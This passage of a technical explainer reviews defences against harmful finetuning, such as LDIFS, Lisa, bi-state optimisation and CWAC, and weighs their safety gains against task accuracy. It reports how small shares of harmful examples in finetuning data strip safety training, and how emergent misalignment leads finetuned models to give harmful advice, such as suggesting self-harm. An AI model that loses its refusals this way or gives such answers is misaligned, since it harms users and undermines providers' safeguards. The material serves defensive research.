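# LDIFS, Lisa and related defences against harmful finetuning: how they limit drift and what they cost in task accuracy

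## What harmful examples in finetuning data do to a safety-trained model

Finetuning is the further training of a language model on a smaller set of examples to make it better at one job, such as labelling customer reviews or answering in a company's house style. Commercial developers usually put a model through safety training first, so that it refuses requests for bomb-making instructions or malware. Finetuning can undo that training. In 2023 researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM finetuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmful examples, through the interface that OpenAI sold to its customers. According to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough to make the model more willing to meet a broad range of harmful requests, including kinds that were not in the training examples. The researchers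 concluded that they had removed a general safeguard rather than taught the model new misbehaviour.

Researchers call this problem harmful finetuning. Some defences strengthen the model before it is finetuned on the customer's data, and others repair it afterwards. LDIFS, Lisa and related methods change the finetuning run to keep the model close to its safety-trained starting point while it learns the customer's task.

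### Who controls what

*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), divides finetuning as a service into two stages. The provider first safety-trains a pretrained model, either on harmful prompts paired with safe answers or with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A customer then uploads examples, and the provider finetunes the model on them, hosts the result on its own servers and sells the customer access to it. Providers seldom repeat the safety training afterwards, because doing so for every request is expensive and may weaken the skill the customer paid for.

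In this threat model, the user controls only the finetuning data. A fraction p of the uploaded examples, called the poison ratio, pair a harmful prompt with a harmful answer, and the rest are ordinary examples of the task. The provider controls the training algorithm and its settings, and may filter the upload. Most defences also assume that the provider has its own safety data, and some assume that it has harmful examples too, which must differ from the attacker's for a test of the defence to be valid. The provider wants a finetuned model that is harmless and performs the task about as well as a model finetuned without a defence.

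A hostile customer might deliberately put harmful examples in the finetuning data, so that the model gives harmful answers from the provider's own servers and the customer can hold the provider liable for them. A careless customer can include harmful examples by collecting data without inspecting it, which Huang and colleagues consider the more common case. A defence has to work in both cases, without the provider knowing which one applies.

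All of this assumes that the provider runs the training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, also describe attackers who can read and edit the weights directly. A defence built into the training loop doesn't stop these attackers, because they can run ordinary finetuning without it. Openly released models need protection built into the weights beforehand, which is harder. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) counts only two published methods, RepNoise and TAR, that come with public models and offer some resistance. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that after tampering, a TAR-defended model had an average refusal score of 0.38 on harmful requests, compared with 0.10 for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

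### Ordinary finetuning and LoRA

Supervised finetuning (SFT) is the undefended baseline. Given m pairs of a prompt x and an answer y, it adjusts the model's weights θ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_{j,t}\mid x_j,\,y_{j,<t})$$

Here π is the probability that the model gives to the next token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. The formula is the same for good and bad answers, so training raises the probability of a harmful answer just as it does for a correct sentiment label.

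Most experiments in this literature train only a small add-on to the weights. The technique, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes a weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

LoRA trains a correction to a weight matrix, formed by multiplying two smaller matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, where r is the rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, rank 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of roughly 16.8 million. That saves memory, which is why a provider serving many customers would want it. LoRA doesn't protect against harmful finetuning, because the correction can grow as large as needed to fit the data, and several of the attacks that Huang and colleagues catalogue used LoRA.

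### Harmful score and finetune accuracy

Researchers measure the outcome with two percentages. The harmful score is the percentage of the model's answers to unseen harmful prompts that a classifier flags as unsafe. Finetune accuracy is the percentage of test items from the user's own task that the model gets right. *Antibody* (2026), whose setup is fairly typical, measures the harmful score on 699 prompts and finetune accuracy for the sentiment task SST-2 on 872 sentences. At those sample sizes, the margin of error is nearly 4 points either way for a harmful score near 50% and about 1.5 points for an accuracy near 95%. Smaller gaps between two defences mean little unless they recur over several runs.

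The usual classifier comes from *BeaverTails* (2023), which also supplied the harmful prompts and answers that most of these experiments use. Huang and colleagues measured its errors: it misses 7.71% of harmful texts (false negatives) and wrongly flags 3.64% of harmless ones (false positives). If a fraction h of a model's answers is truly harmful, the expected score is therefore

$$s = 0.9229\,h + 0.0364\,(1-h)$$

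A model that never misbehaved would still score about 3.6, and one that always did would score about 92, so differences between models shrink by roughly a ninth. That is tolerable for ranking defences if the classifier's error rates hold for the answers being scored, but they may not. *Legilimens* (2024), a study of content moderation, reported that the classifier's false negative rate was 8.1% on BeaverTails text but 27% on an adversarial variant of the same data.

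Measured safety also depends on the choice of prompts. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares four sets of safety prompts on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model finetuned on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model looked clearly safer after finetuning on one set of prompts and less safe on another. Some papers have GPT-4 grade answers on a five-point scale instead of using this classifier. A harmful score of 40 in one paper and 30 in another is therefore no evidence that the second paper's defence works better.

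### Five per cent is enough

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) give the standard demonstration in *Lisa*. They took a version of Llama2-7B without safety training and safety-trained it on BeaverTails. They then finetuned it with rank-8 LoRA on 5,000 examples from SST-2, a set of short texts to label as positive or negative, and replaced a growing share of those examples with harmful ones. With no harmful examples, the model had a harmful score of 34.6 and an accuracy of 95.30%. Making 5% of the examples harmful (250 examples) raised the harmful score by 14.5 points to 49.1, while accuracy stayed at 95.30%. Increasing the share to 30% raised the harmful score only a little more, to 53.6.

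A provider who watches only task accuracy will therefore see nothing wrong. The number of harmful examples matters, as well as their share. In the same paper, with that share fixed at 10%, the harmful score was 44.7 with 1,000 training examples and 51.0 with 2,000, then levelled off.

Without any safety training, the same Llama2-7B finetuned on clean SST-2 data had a harmful score of 24.1, lower than the safety-trained model's 34.6. A plausible explanation is that a raw model finetuned on sentiment labels answers harmful prompts with something short and useless, which the classifier doesn't flag. With 5% harmful data, its score rose to 54.9. A low harmful score can reflect incompetence rather than safety, so it needs to be read alongside a measure of what the model can still do.

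The problem also occurs in models newer than Llama2-7B. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, repeated the experiment on Qwen-3.5-4B with 1,000 training examples and three random seeds. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports comparable figures for Qwen2.5-7B. All the rows below are for SFT without a defence.

| Model | Source | Harmful score without poison | At 5% | At 10% | At the highest ratio | Accuracy on the poisoned task data |
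|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Huang and colleagues | 34.6 (clean finetuning) | 49.1 | 51.6 | 53.6 (at 30%) | 95.0–95.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | *Safety Anchor* | – | 66.5 | 68.7 | 70.5 (at 30%) | 95.1–95.6% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | Entesari and Fazlyab | 35.0 (before finetuning) | 42.5 | 43.7 | 54.6 (at 50%) | 97.3–98.5% |

The Qwen-3.5-4B row is the most recent, but its comparison is slightly different because the starting figure describes the model before any finetuning. Part of the rise to 42.5 may therefore come from finetuning itself rather than the harmful examples, since Li and colleagues found in their own tests that purely benign examples can weaken a model's safety. The rise from 42.5 to 54.6 is easier to attribute to the harmful examples because only the poison ratio changed.

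The starting models are also less safe than the word "safety-trained" suggests, so much of this literature measures how well a defence preserves a fairly weak safeguard. Entesari and Fazlyab began with the developers' instruction-tuned models and added a round of safety training on BeaverTails. This lowered the harmful score of Qwen-3.5-4B from 43.0 to 35.0 but raised that of Llama-3.1-8B from 55.3 to 78.6.

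Safety falls more steeply in models that start with strong safeguards. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) takes five instruction-tuned models that complied with almost no harmful requests and finetunes them on 300 harmful examples with no benign data. All five then complied more than 96% of the time. More capable models do not seem to be more robust, either. In *Q-realign* (2026), Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B learned the user's task better than the chat version of Llama2-7B but lost more of their safety when 10% of the finetuning data was harmful.

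### Why not just filter the data?

Screening the upload is the obvious remedy, but it helps less as the share of harmful examples grows. In an upload of 5,000 examples, 500 of them harmful, the BeaverTails classifier would miss about 39 harmful examples and wrongly remove about 164 harmless ones, so just under 1% of the remaining data would be harmful. If half the upload were harmful, the share after filtering would still be above 7%. Measured results show the same pattern. When Huang and colleagues filtered the data before SFT, the harmful score fell from 46.2 to 35.0 with 10% harmful data, about what clean data gives. It fell only from 46.2 to 41.2 with 50% harmful data, and from 45.4 to 43.2 with 80%.

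Even these figures may overstate how well the filter works, because the same classifier screened the data and scored the answers. Harm that the classifier fails to recognise stays in the training data and is also missed in the scoring. Attackers can exploit this weakness with disguised harmful examples or with data that look innocent. Stanford HAI reported that the GPT-3.5 experiment had some success with examples that moderation tools did not flag.

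Providers describe their safety checks on finetuning only in outline. Microsoft tells Azure customers that it automatically checks training data for named categories of harmful content and fails the job if any exceeds a set severity. It then tests the finetuned model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI has also promised checks on all finetuned models, on the *Safety checks* page of its developer documentation. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, customers complain that their files were rejected without an explanation of what triggered the rejection. OpenAI is now closing its finetuning platform, which, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, no longer takes new users and lets existing ones start training jobs only "for the coming months".

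These published measures act before or after the training run, while a distance-limiting defence acts during it, on the data the filter has not removed.

### Three ways to measure how far a model has moved

The case for limiting distance rests on a correlation. In experiments with Llama2-7B and SST-2, Huang and colleagues found that as they raised the poison ratio, the model's loss on its original safety data also rose, meaning that it gave less probability to the safe answers it had learned. Its internal features, which are the activations that each attention layer produces when the model reads that safety data, also drifted further. They call the drift a plausible cause of the harm, and the correlation alone can't support a stronger claim.

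They also found that training on harmful examples lowers the loss on other harmful answers that the model wasn't trained on. So the model may be forgetting how to refuse, recovering harmful knowledge from pretraining, or both. Keeping the model close to its starting point should help in either case, if the distance measure captures the relevant changes.

There are three candidates. Write θ₀ for the safety-trained weights and θ for the finetuned ones. Weight distance compares the parameters directly:

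$$d_{\text{weight}} = \lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2}$$

Feature distance feeds the same n inputs to both models and compares their internal activations h:

$$d_{\text{feature}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert h_\theta(x_i)-h_{\theta_0}(x_i)\rVert_2$$

KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) compares the probabilities that come out at the end. For one input x, summing over the possible next tokens y,

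$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_y \pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

KL divergence is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every output, and swapping the models generally changes its value. LDIFS penalises the distance between the finetuned model's features and those of the original model. Lisa alternates between training on safety data and user data, and uses a proximal term to penalise the squared distance between the current weights and a recent checkpoint.

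A model with two parameters shows how badly the three can disagree. Let it compute a feature h = ax from its input, multiply that by b, and refuse with probability σ(abx), where σ is the logistic function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Safety training has left it at a = 1, b = 4. For the input x = 1 it refuses 98% of the time. Now suppose that finetuning moves it to one of three places:

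| New (a, b) | Weight distance | Feature distance | Probability of refusing | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 4.24 | 3 | 98% | 0 |
| (0, 4) | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.60 |
| (1, 0) | 4 | 0 | 50% | 0.60 |

In the first row the weights move furthest, but the behaviour does not change on any input because the product ab is still 4. A penalty on weight distance would penalise this harmless change more than the one in the second row, which halves the model's refusals. In the third row, the damage happens after the layer where the features are measured, so the feature distance is zero and a feature penalty would not penalise it. Weights in real networks can also change without affecting behaviour. In LoRA, for example, doubling B and halving A leaves the correction BA unchanged.

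KL divergence measures changes in behaviour directly, but only on the inputs where it is computed, and feature distance has the same limit. A provider can hold both near zero on its own safety prompts and still get a harmful answer to a prompt outside that set. Weight distance is a cruder measure, but it needs no prompts. A model whose weights have barely moved is unlikely to have changed its answers much on any prompt, unless the small change happens to be in a harmful direction, as in the second row.

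## LDIFS: penalising changes in internal features

LDIFS, short for "ℓ2 distance in feature space", adds feature distance to the training loss. It comes from work on image models that involved no harmful data. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, mostly studied CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP recognises a wide range of objects and scenes, and finetuning can make it better at one narrow job, such as telling forest from farmland in satellite photographs. The researchers found that finetuning also made it worse at recognising almost everything else, which they called "concept forgetting".

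A provider of language models has much the same problem with refusals, which the customer's examples rarely exercise.

### Measuring what a model has forgotten

Nobody can list everything CLIP knows, so Mukhoti and colleagues tested it on datasets other than the one they finetuned it on. Their test is the linear probe. It freezes the image encoder, which is the part of CLIP that turns a picture into a vector of numbers, and trains only a linear classifier on those vectors for some dataset D. The test accuracy of that classifier is A. They measured A with the pretrained encoder θ₀ and again with the finetuned encoder θ, and took the difference:

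$$\Delta_{\text{LP}}(D) = A(\theta, D) - A(\theta_0, D)$$

A value of −5 means finetuning on one task lowered the encoder's accuracy on another by five percentage points. A positive value means finetuning on the first task improved accuracy on the second.

CLIP can also classify pictures without a trained classifier, by comparing the picture's vector with the vectors that its text encoder gives for the class names. The researchers chose not to use this accuracy as their measure because finetuning the image encoder alone moves its vectors out of alignment with the text encoder's. The accuracy can therefore fall even when the image features still separate the classes well.

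Measuring forgetting with a linear probe makes sense for images but carries over less well to safety. The probe shows whether the features still contain some information, but the model may no longer act on it. A finetuned language model might still represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway, in which case a probe for harmfulness would detect no forgetting.

### From weight distance to feature distance

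Mukhoti and colleagues first compared six existing ways of finetuning CLIP on ten image tasks, and all six caused forgetting. The mildest was L2SP, a method from 2018 that adds the squared weight distance to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{L2SP}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, the image-classification counterpart of the SFT loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the unpenalised methods, the weights and features moved steadily away from those of the pretrained model, whereas with L2SP they moved away at first and then partly back.

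The researchers had two reasons to think that a feature penalty would work better than a weight penalty. A weight penalty rules out some harmless changes, as in the two-parameter model above. A model whose weights must stay close to their original values may also be unable to learn the new task well while keeping its old knowledge. They presented this as a conjecture, supported at that stage by a correlation across a handful of methods, in which more feature drift went with more forgetting.

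LDIFS puts the conjecture into practice by replacing the weight distance with a feature distance, averaged over the N finetuning examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LDIFS}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\Phi_\theta(x_i)-\Phi_{\theta_0}(x_i)\rVert_2^2$$

The vector Φ joins together the activations from five points spread through the network. In the version of CLIP that most of the experiments used, each point supplies 38,400 numbers, which makes 192,000 in all. LDIFS scales the activations at each point to length 1 before joining them. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 depends only on the angle between them, so the penalty for one picture is

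$$\sum_{l=1}^{5} 2\,(1-\cos_l)$$

where cos_l is the cosine similarity between the old and new activations at point l. The penalty therefore lies between 0 and 20 and ignores changes in the overall size of the activations.

Mukhoti and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.01 to 100 and chose 10. At that strength, a picture whose activations keep a cosine similarity of 0.99 at all five points adds 1.0 to the loss, about as much as the cross-entropy loss for a picture whose correct label gets a probability of 37%. They based their choice on accuracy on the new task rather than how much the model forgot. A provider who chose λ the same way for a safety defence could end up with a penalty too weak to protect the model.

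In a test on EuroSAT satellite images, penalising changes in only the last layer's features worked much less well than penalising changes at all five points, which include intermediate layers.

### One training step

A training step with LDIFS needs two models: the one in training and a frozen copy of the original.

1. The model in training processes a batch of examples (128 pictures in the CLIP experiments). The training program computes the ordinary loss and stores the activations at the chosen points.
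2. The frozen copy processes the same batch, and the program stores its activations too.
3. The program scales both sets of activations, computes the average squared distance between them, multiplies it by λ and adds the result to the ordinary loss.
4. The optimiser updates the model in training to reduce the total. The frozen copy stays as it was.

At the first step the two models are identical, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero and the update is the same as in SFT. The penalty starts pulling the features back only after they have moved.

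### What the image experiments found

After finetuning, the LDIFS model had the features closest to those of the pretrained model. Its weights were closer to the pretrained ones than those of models trained without a penalty, but farther than those of the L2SP model, so LDIFS limits weight drift only indirectly. Although the penalty was applied only to EuroSAT data when finetuning on EuroSAT, the features also stayed close to the original ones on three other datasets.

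The table compares ordinary finetuning with L2SP and LDIFS. Accuracy is measured on the finetuning task, and forgetting is the average change in linear-probe accuracy on the other datasets, in percentage points. The last row averages Mukhoti and colleagues' published figures for all ten tasks.

| Finetuning task | Accuracy: SFT | L2SP | LDIFS | Change on other tasks: SFT | L2SP | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
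| SVHN (house numbers) | 97.5% | 96.54% | 96.95% | −8.73 | −2.11 | −0.29 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98.53% | 95.0% | 97.81% | −0.94 | +1.18 | +1.27 |
| Mean of ten tasks | 91.6% | 90.7% | 91.7% | −2.6 | +0.3 | +0.9 |

On SVHN, LDIFS lost about half a point of accuracy and avoided nearly all the forgetting. On GTSRB, L2SP prevented forgetting almost as well but lost 3.5 points of accuracy, compared with 0.7 for LDIFS. The ten-task averages are more like the GTSRB results, in that L2SP removes most of the forgetting and the main advantage of LDIFS is that it loses less accuracy. The averages make LDIFS look slightly better than it is on most tasks, because they include a gain of 3 points over SFT on DTD, a texture dataset with only 1,880 training images. On the other nine tasks, LDIFS is on average 0.2 points less accurate than SFT, and L2SP 1.2 points.

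All these runs initialised the new classifier layer from a trained linear probe, which itself reduces forgetting. When the researchers initialised that layer from CLIP's text encoder instead, SFT on GTSRB lowered accuracy on other tasks by 5.9 points rather than 0.94.

The ranking was the same for nine models from four families, all finetuned on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. LDIFS caused the least forgetting in every model, although one still lost 0.94 points on other tasks.

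Mukhoti and colleagues also finetuned CLIP on three tasks in a row, beginning with house numbers. By the end, accuracy on house numbers had fallen by 6.5 points with SFT, 4.5 with L2SP and 0.4 with LDIFS. Retraining at each stage on all the data so far gave slightly higher accuracy on the earlier tasks than LDIFS. This weakly suggests that a provider who still has the old data may do better to reuse it than to rely on a penalty.

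### Moving the penalty to a language model

To use LDIFS as a safety measure, a provider takes the safety-trained model as the frozen reference and computes the penalty on the customer's examples. The provider needs no safety data and doesn't have to know which examples are harmful.

Huang and colleagues' survey lists LDIFS as the earliest defence at the finetuning stage and notes that its original tests used only harmless image tasks. The original LDIFS penalises the squared Euclidean distance between activations, though the survey inaccurately describes this penalty as a KL regulariser.

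The case for LDIFS as a defence begins with a theoretical argument. A language model computes next-token probabilities from its last layer's activations, so finetuning must change those activations to replace a refusal with a harmful answer, unless it changes the output layer itself. A penalty on feature distance discourages that change and should therefore slow the learning of harmful answers. Because the penalty applies to harmful and benign examples alike, it should also slow the learning of useful outputs, such as sentiment labels or worked sums. It favours safety only if harmful answers need larger changes in the features than useful ones do.

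The LDIFS penalty may not preserve refusal, because refusing may depend on a small part of the activations. Suppose it depends on a single direction that accounts for 1% of an activation vector's squared length. Removing that direction completely would leave a cosine similarity of about 0.995 with the original vector. Before multiplying by λ, it would add only 0.01 to the penalty at that layer, out of a possible 4.

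The penalty also covers few of the situations where refusal matters. During training, the model reads each harmful answer as given text. At the start of the answer, the reference activations come from a model that is about to refuse. After that, they come from a model reading a harmful answer already under way, and preserving them does little to preserve refusals. If 5% of the examples are harmful, the penalty on the other 95% is computed only on harmless prompts. Protection would then depend on the kind of carry-over to other inputs that the EuroSAT experiment showed for images.

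LDIFS is also limited by the quality of its reference model. Mukhoti and colleagues warned that it can preserve a model's biases and unwanted behaviours along with its knowledge. If the safety-trained model's safeguards are weak, LDIFS would at best keep them from getting weaker.

### A test on emergent misalignment

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tests LDIFS on a related problem. In emergent misalignment, a model finetuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can start to misbehave on unrelated questions. For instance, it might suggest self-harm to someone who asks an everyday lifestyle question.

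The researchers finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rank-32 LoRA on four datasets of subtly bad answers, about code, law, medicine and security. The LDIFS penalty covered every fifth layer and all token positions. With LoRA, the reference doesn't need a second copy of the model, because switching off the adapter (the trained low-rank matrices) restores the original. They then asked each finetuned model 24 open-ended questions and had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers. They also trained the model on two harmless but unfamiliar tasks, which were algebra with the operators' meanings swapped and questions about texts in Faroese. The last column shows results for a penalty on KL divergence, computed on the same training data.

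| Measure | No defence | LDIFS | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers after training on code | 4.0% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| After law | 25.3% | 26.8% | 2.2% |
| After medicine | 19.8% | 20.2% | 1.6% |
| After security | 26.3% | 24.4% | 2.0% |
| Accuracy on swapped algebra (mean of three levels) | 34.0% | 34.0% | 0.3% |
| Accuracy on Faroese questions | 41.6% | 39.5% | 44.6% |

LDIFS had almost no effect on misalignment and reduced accuracy little or not at all. The KL penalty removed about nine-tenths of the misaligned answers but stopped the model from learning the swapped algebra. The two penalties have such different effects that the survey's wording could mislead a reader who wanted to use one of them.

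The most likely explanation is that the LDIFS penalty was too weak to affect training. The model learned to give bad answers on each dataset's own subject about as well with LDIFS as without it. Kaczér and colleagues used λ = 1, one-tenth of the value in the CLIP experiments, but the two values can't be compared because their formula doesn't scale activations to length 1. They tried several strengths and chose this one for its balance between safety and learning, which suggests that stronger penalties were no better overall.

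Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two may be noise. The tests also differ from the usual harmful-finetuning experiment, because every example in the four datasets was bad but none was blatantly so. They therefore give little evidence of how LDIFS would handle an uploaded dataset in which 10% of the examples are openly harmful.

### Penalising only the features that matter for safety

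Later methods also penalise changes in features, but in fewer of them. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) focuses on the single direction in a model's activations that is most closely tied to refusing. It tracked that direction in three language models during ordinary instruction finetuning. The direction drifted in all three, most sharply early in training, and much of the change had happened by the end of the first epoch (one pass through the data). This is a potential problem for LDIFS, whose penalty starts at zero and is weakest early in training. The paper calls the link between this drift and the loss of safety a guess.

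*BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses an activation vector as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given input. The method picks out two sets of these features. Those in K⁺ rise when a model becomes misaligned, and those in K⁻ fall. If z is a feature's value in the model being trained and z⁰ is its value in the original, the penalty at each token of the training answer is

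$$\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\;z_k-z_k^0)^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\;z_k^0-z_k)^2$$

The method does not penalise decreases in K⁺ features or in features outside the two sets. It should therefore restrict learning of the customer's task less than LDIFS does, provided that the chosen features cause the misbehaviour. Like LDIFS, it computes the penalty on the customer's examples.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, changed the inputs as well. Their method, CWAC, also selects features with a sparse autoencoder, but it computes the penalty on the provider's own harmful prompts, a fresh batch of which goes through the model at every training step. It combines this with a restriction on weight changes, because they argue that neither kind of limit is enough alone. For a layer with weights W, input activations h and activation function f, they approximate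 the change in the layer's output as

$$\Delta y \approx f'(W_0h_0)\odot\left(W_0\,\Delta h+\Delta W\,h_0\right)$$

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The first term in the brackets comes from changes in the layer's input and the second from changes in its weights. Holding one of them at zero leaves the other free.

The argument is convincing against feature penalties, which constrain the model only on the prompts used to compute them, but it is weaker against weight penalties. For the same text, a layer's input changes only if the weights in earlier layers have changed, so a penalty that kept all the weights fixed would also keep the activations fixed. The argument does apply to methods that protect only some layers, and to small weight changes that add up over many layers.

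Peng and colleagues finetuned Llama-2-7B-chat on SST-2, the sentiment task, and report that CWAC cut the harmful score from 72.7 to 10.5 when 5% of the examples were harmful, and from 82.0 to 30.8 when half were. Accuracy was within half a point of SFT in both cases. A version with only the feature penalty had lower harmful scores than two defences that restrict weights, though the full method did best. The protection weakened as training became more aggressive, and the harmful score was 68 at a learning rate of 0.0001.

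The comparison doesn't include LDIFS, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from selecting features and how much from using harmful prompts. On a set of medical questions, Mistral-7B reached 64.5% accuracy with SFT and 90.7% with CWAC. A restriction on training is unlikely to add 26 points by itself, so the SFT run was probably poorly tuned, and comparisons with it may understate how much the defence reduces accuracy.

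## Lisa: alternating between safety data and user data while limiting weight movement

LDIFS computes its penalty on the user's examples, few of which call for a refusal. Lisa (short for "lazy safety alignment"), developed by Huang and colleagues, uses the provider's own safety data during finetuning. Training alternates between safety data and user data, and a penalty limits how far the weights move between switches. The alternation and the penalty are both meant to address weaknesses in the simpler method of mixing the two kinds of data.

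### Mixing safety examples into the user's data

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) mixed safety examples into the finetuning data of three models that had no safety training. They started with 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the questions as instructions and supplied safe answers, most of them refusals. They then added 100 to 2,000 of these pairs to 20,000 ordinary instructions and finetuned the models on the mixtures with LoRA. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, about 2% to 5% of the training set, made the answers substantially less harmful and hardly changed scores on standard benchmarks. Later papers call this method SafeInstr.

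Adding safety examples had a drawback that did not show up in the benchmarks. With 2,000 of them, the model treated more than half of 50 harmless questions as dangerous because they resembled unsafe ones ("Where can I shoot a photo?"). Safety examples phrased as questions also gave less protection against harmful requests phrased as instructions.

VLGuard applies the same idea to models that take pictures as well as text. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, collected about 3,000 safety examples and mixed them into the training data of LLaVA-v1.5-7B, where they made up 0.3% of the total. The model then answered 0.9% of harmful requests about harmless pictures, down from 87.5%. It also answered fewer harmless but alarming-sounding questions, 82.4% compared with 91.2% before. When the finished model was instead finetuned on safety data alone, it answered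 only 41.6% of these harmless questions, and the researchers needed to add 5,000 ordinary examples to bring that back to about 81%.

Neither study put harmful examples into the training data on purpose, so neither shows how well mixing withstands an attack.

Zong and colleagues describe the extra computation from mixing in safety data as negligible, which is true when 3,000 examples are added to a training set of many hundreds of thousands, but a customer's upload is much smaller. When Huang and colleagues tested VLGuard as a defence for text models, they added 1,000 safety examples to 5,000 user examples, so each pass through the data took 20% more steps. Each step also took 6% longer than under SFT, probably because the safety answers are longer than one-word sentiment labels. Together, these add about 27% to the computing time for the same amount of training on the user's data, and the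 provider needs this extra time for every customer.

### Bi-state optimisation

Huang and colleagues' first idea was to keep the two kinds of data apart and alternate between them. They call this bi-state optimisation (BSO). Let f(w) be the ordinary next-token loss on the safety data for a model with weights w, and h(w) the same loss on the user's data, including any harmful examples in it. The aim is to make the sum small:

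$$\min_w\; f(w)+h(w)$$

Starting from the safety-trained model, a BSO run goes as follows:

1. Train for K₁ steps on batches of safety data only.
2. Train for K₂ steps on batches of user data only.
3. Repeat both phases for T cycles, then hand over the model as it stands after the last user phase.

For theoretical support, Huang and colleagues cite *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024). It proves that training on one objective and then another gives a worse compromise than training on both jointly, because the model gradually forgets the first. This support is indirect, because the paper concerns the developer's own two stages of training, supervised finetuning followed by learning from preferences, rather than finetuning on an upload that contains harmful examples.

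With 500 steps in each phase, BSO reduced harmfulness somewhat. On Llama2-7B finetuned on SST-2, the sentiment task, it lowered the harmful score from 49.1 to 41.7 when 5% of the examples were harmful, and from 51.6 to 46.0 at 10%. At 40%, the reduction was only 2 points. Accuracy was about the same as with SFT or slightly higher.

With an even split, however, the run must be twice as long to give the user's data as many steps as SFT would. Huang and colleagues therefore tried smaller values of K₁, keeping each cycle at 1,000 steps and the poison ratio at 10%. The harmful score was 46.0 at 500/500 (safety steps first), 48.4 at 100/900 and 51.6 at 0/1000, which is SFT. The 100/900 split, which is more practical for a provider, lost about two-fifths of the reduction in harmful score that BSO achieved at 500/500.

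At 100/900, BSO also did worse than plain mixing, scoring 49.0 against 43.9 for VLGuard in the same experiment. This makes sense given the order of the phases. Mixing spreads safety examples throughout training, whereas BSO trains on user data for 900 steps at a time with no safety examples to counter the harmful ones, and the customer receives the model at the end of one of these stretches.

To find the cause, Huang and colleagues saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, at each switch and tracked the distance between the model's weights and the checkpoint from the previous phase. The 900/100 split had the smallest distance and the lowest loss on the safety data. It was also the only split whose gradient on the summed loss kept shrinking towards zero. They called the problem "excess drift", meaning that in a long phase the model moves so far towards the optimum for one dataset that it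 loses what it had learned from the other.

They offer this as a conjecture, and the comparison can't confirm or refute it. A run with only 100 user steps per cycle will have both a lower safety loss and less movement towards the user's data, whether or not the movement causes the damage. A better test is to limit the movement while keeping the step counts the same, as Lisa does.

### The proximal term

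Lisa keeps the alternation and adds a penalty on squared weight distance to the loss in each phase. Write w_t for the checkpoint at the end of user phase t. The next cycle solves two problems in turn:

$$\tilde w_{t+1}=\arg\min_w\; f(w)+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w-w_t\rVert^2 \qquad\text{(safety phase, } K_1\text{ steps)}$$

$$w_{t+1}=\arg\min_w\; h(w)+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w-\tilde w_{t+1}\rVert^2 \qquad\text{(user phase, } K_2\text{ steps)}$$

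The penalty is called the proximal term, and ρ sets its strength. In the user phase it adds ρ(w − w̃) to the gradient, so each step pulls the model back towards its weights at the end of the last safety phase, and the pull grows with the distance. In the safety phase, the pull is towards the weights at the end of the last user phase. The default settings are K₁ = 100, K₂ = 900 and ρ = 1. With LoRA, only the adapter weights can move, so only they contribute to the distance.

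L2SP, the weight penalty from the image experiments, measures distance from the original model throughout training, whereas Lisa's proximal term measures it from a reference point that changes at every switch. The proximal term therefore limits how far the model moves in one phase, but not its distance from the safety-trained model after many cycles. Over the whole run, only the training on safety data limits that drift.

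### One update by hand

A toy model with a single weight w shows what the penalty does. Its safety loss, f(w) = w²/2, is lowest at w = 0, and its user loss, h(w) = (w − 4)²/2, is lowest at w = 4. Their sum is lowest at w = 2. Training starts from the safety-trained model at w = 0.

The first safety phase changes nothing, since the weight is already at the best point for safety, so w̃ = 0. The user phase then minimises (w − 4)²/2 + ρw²/2. Setting the derivative to zero gives

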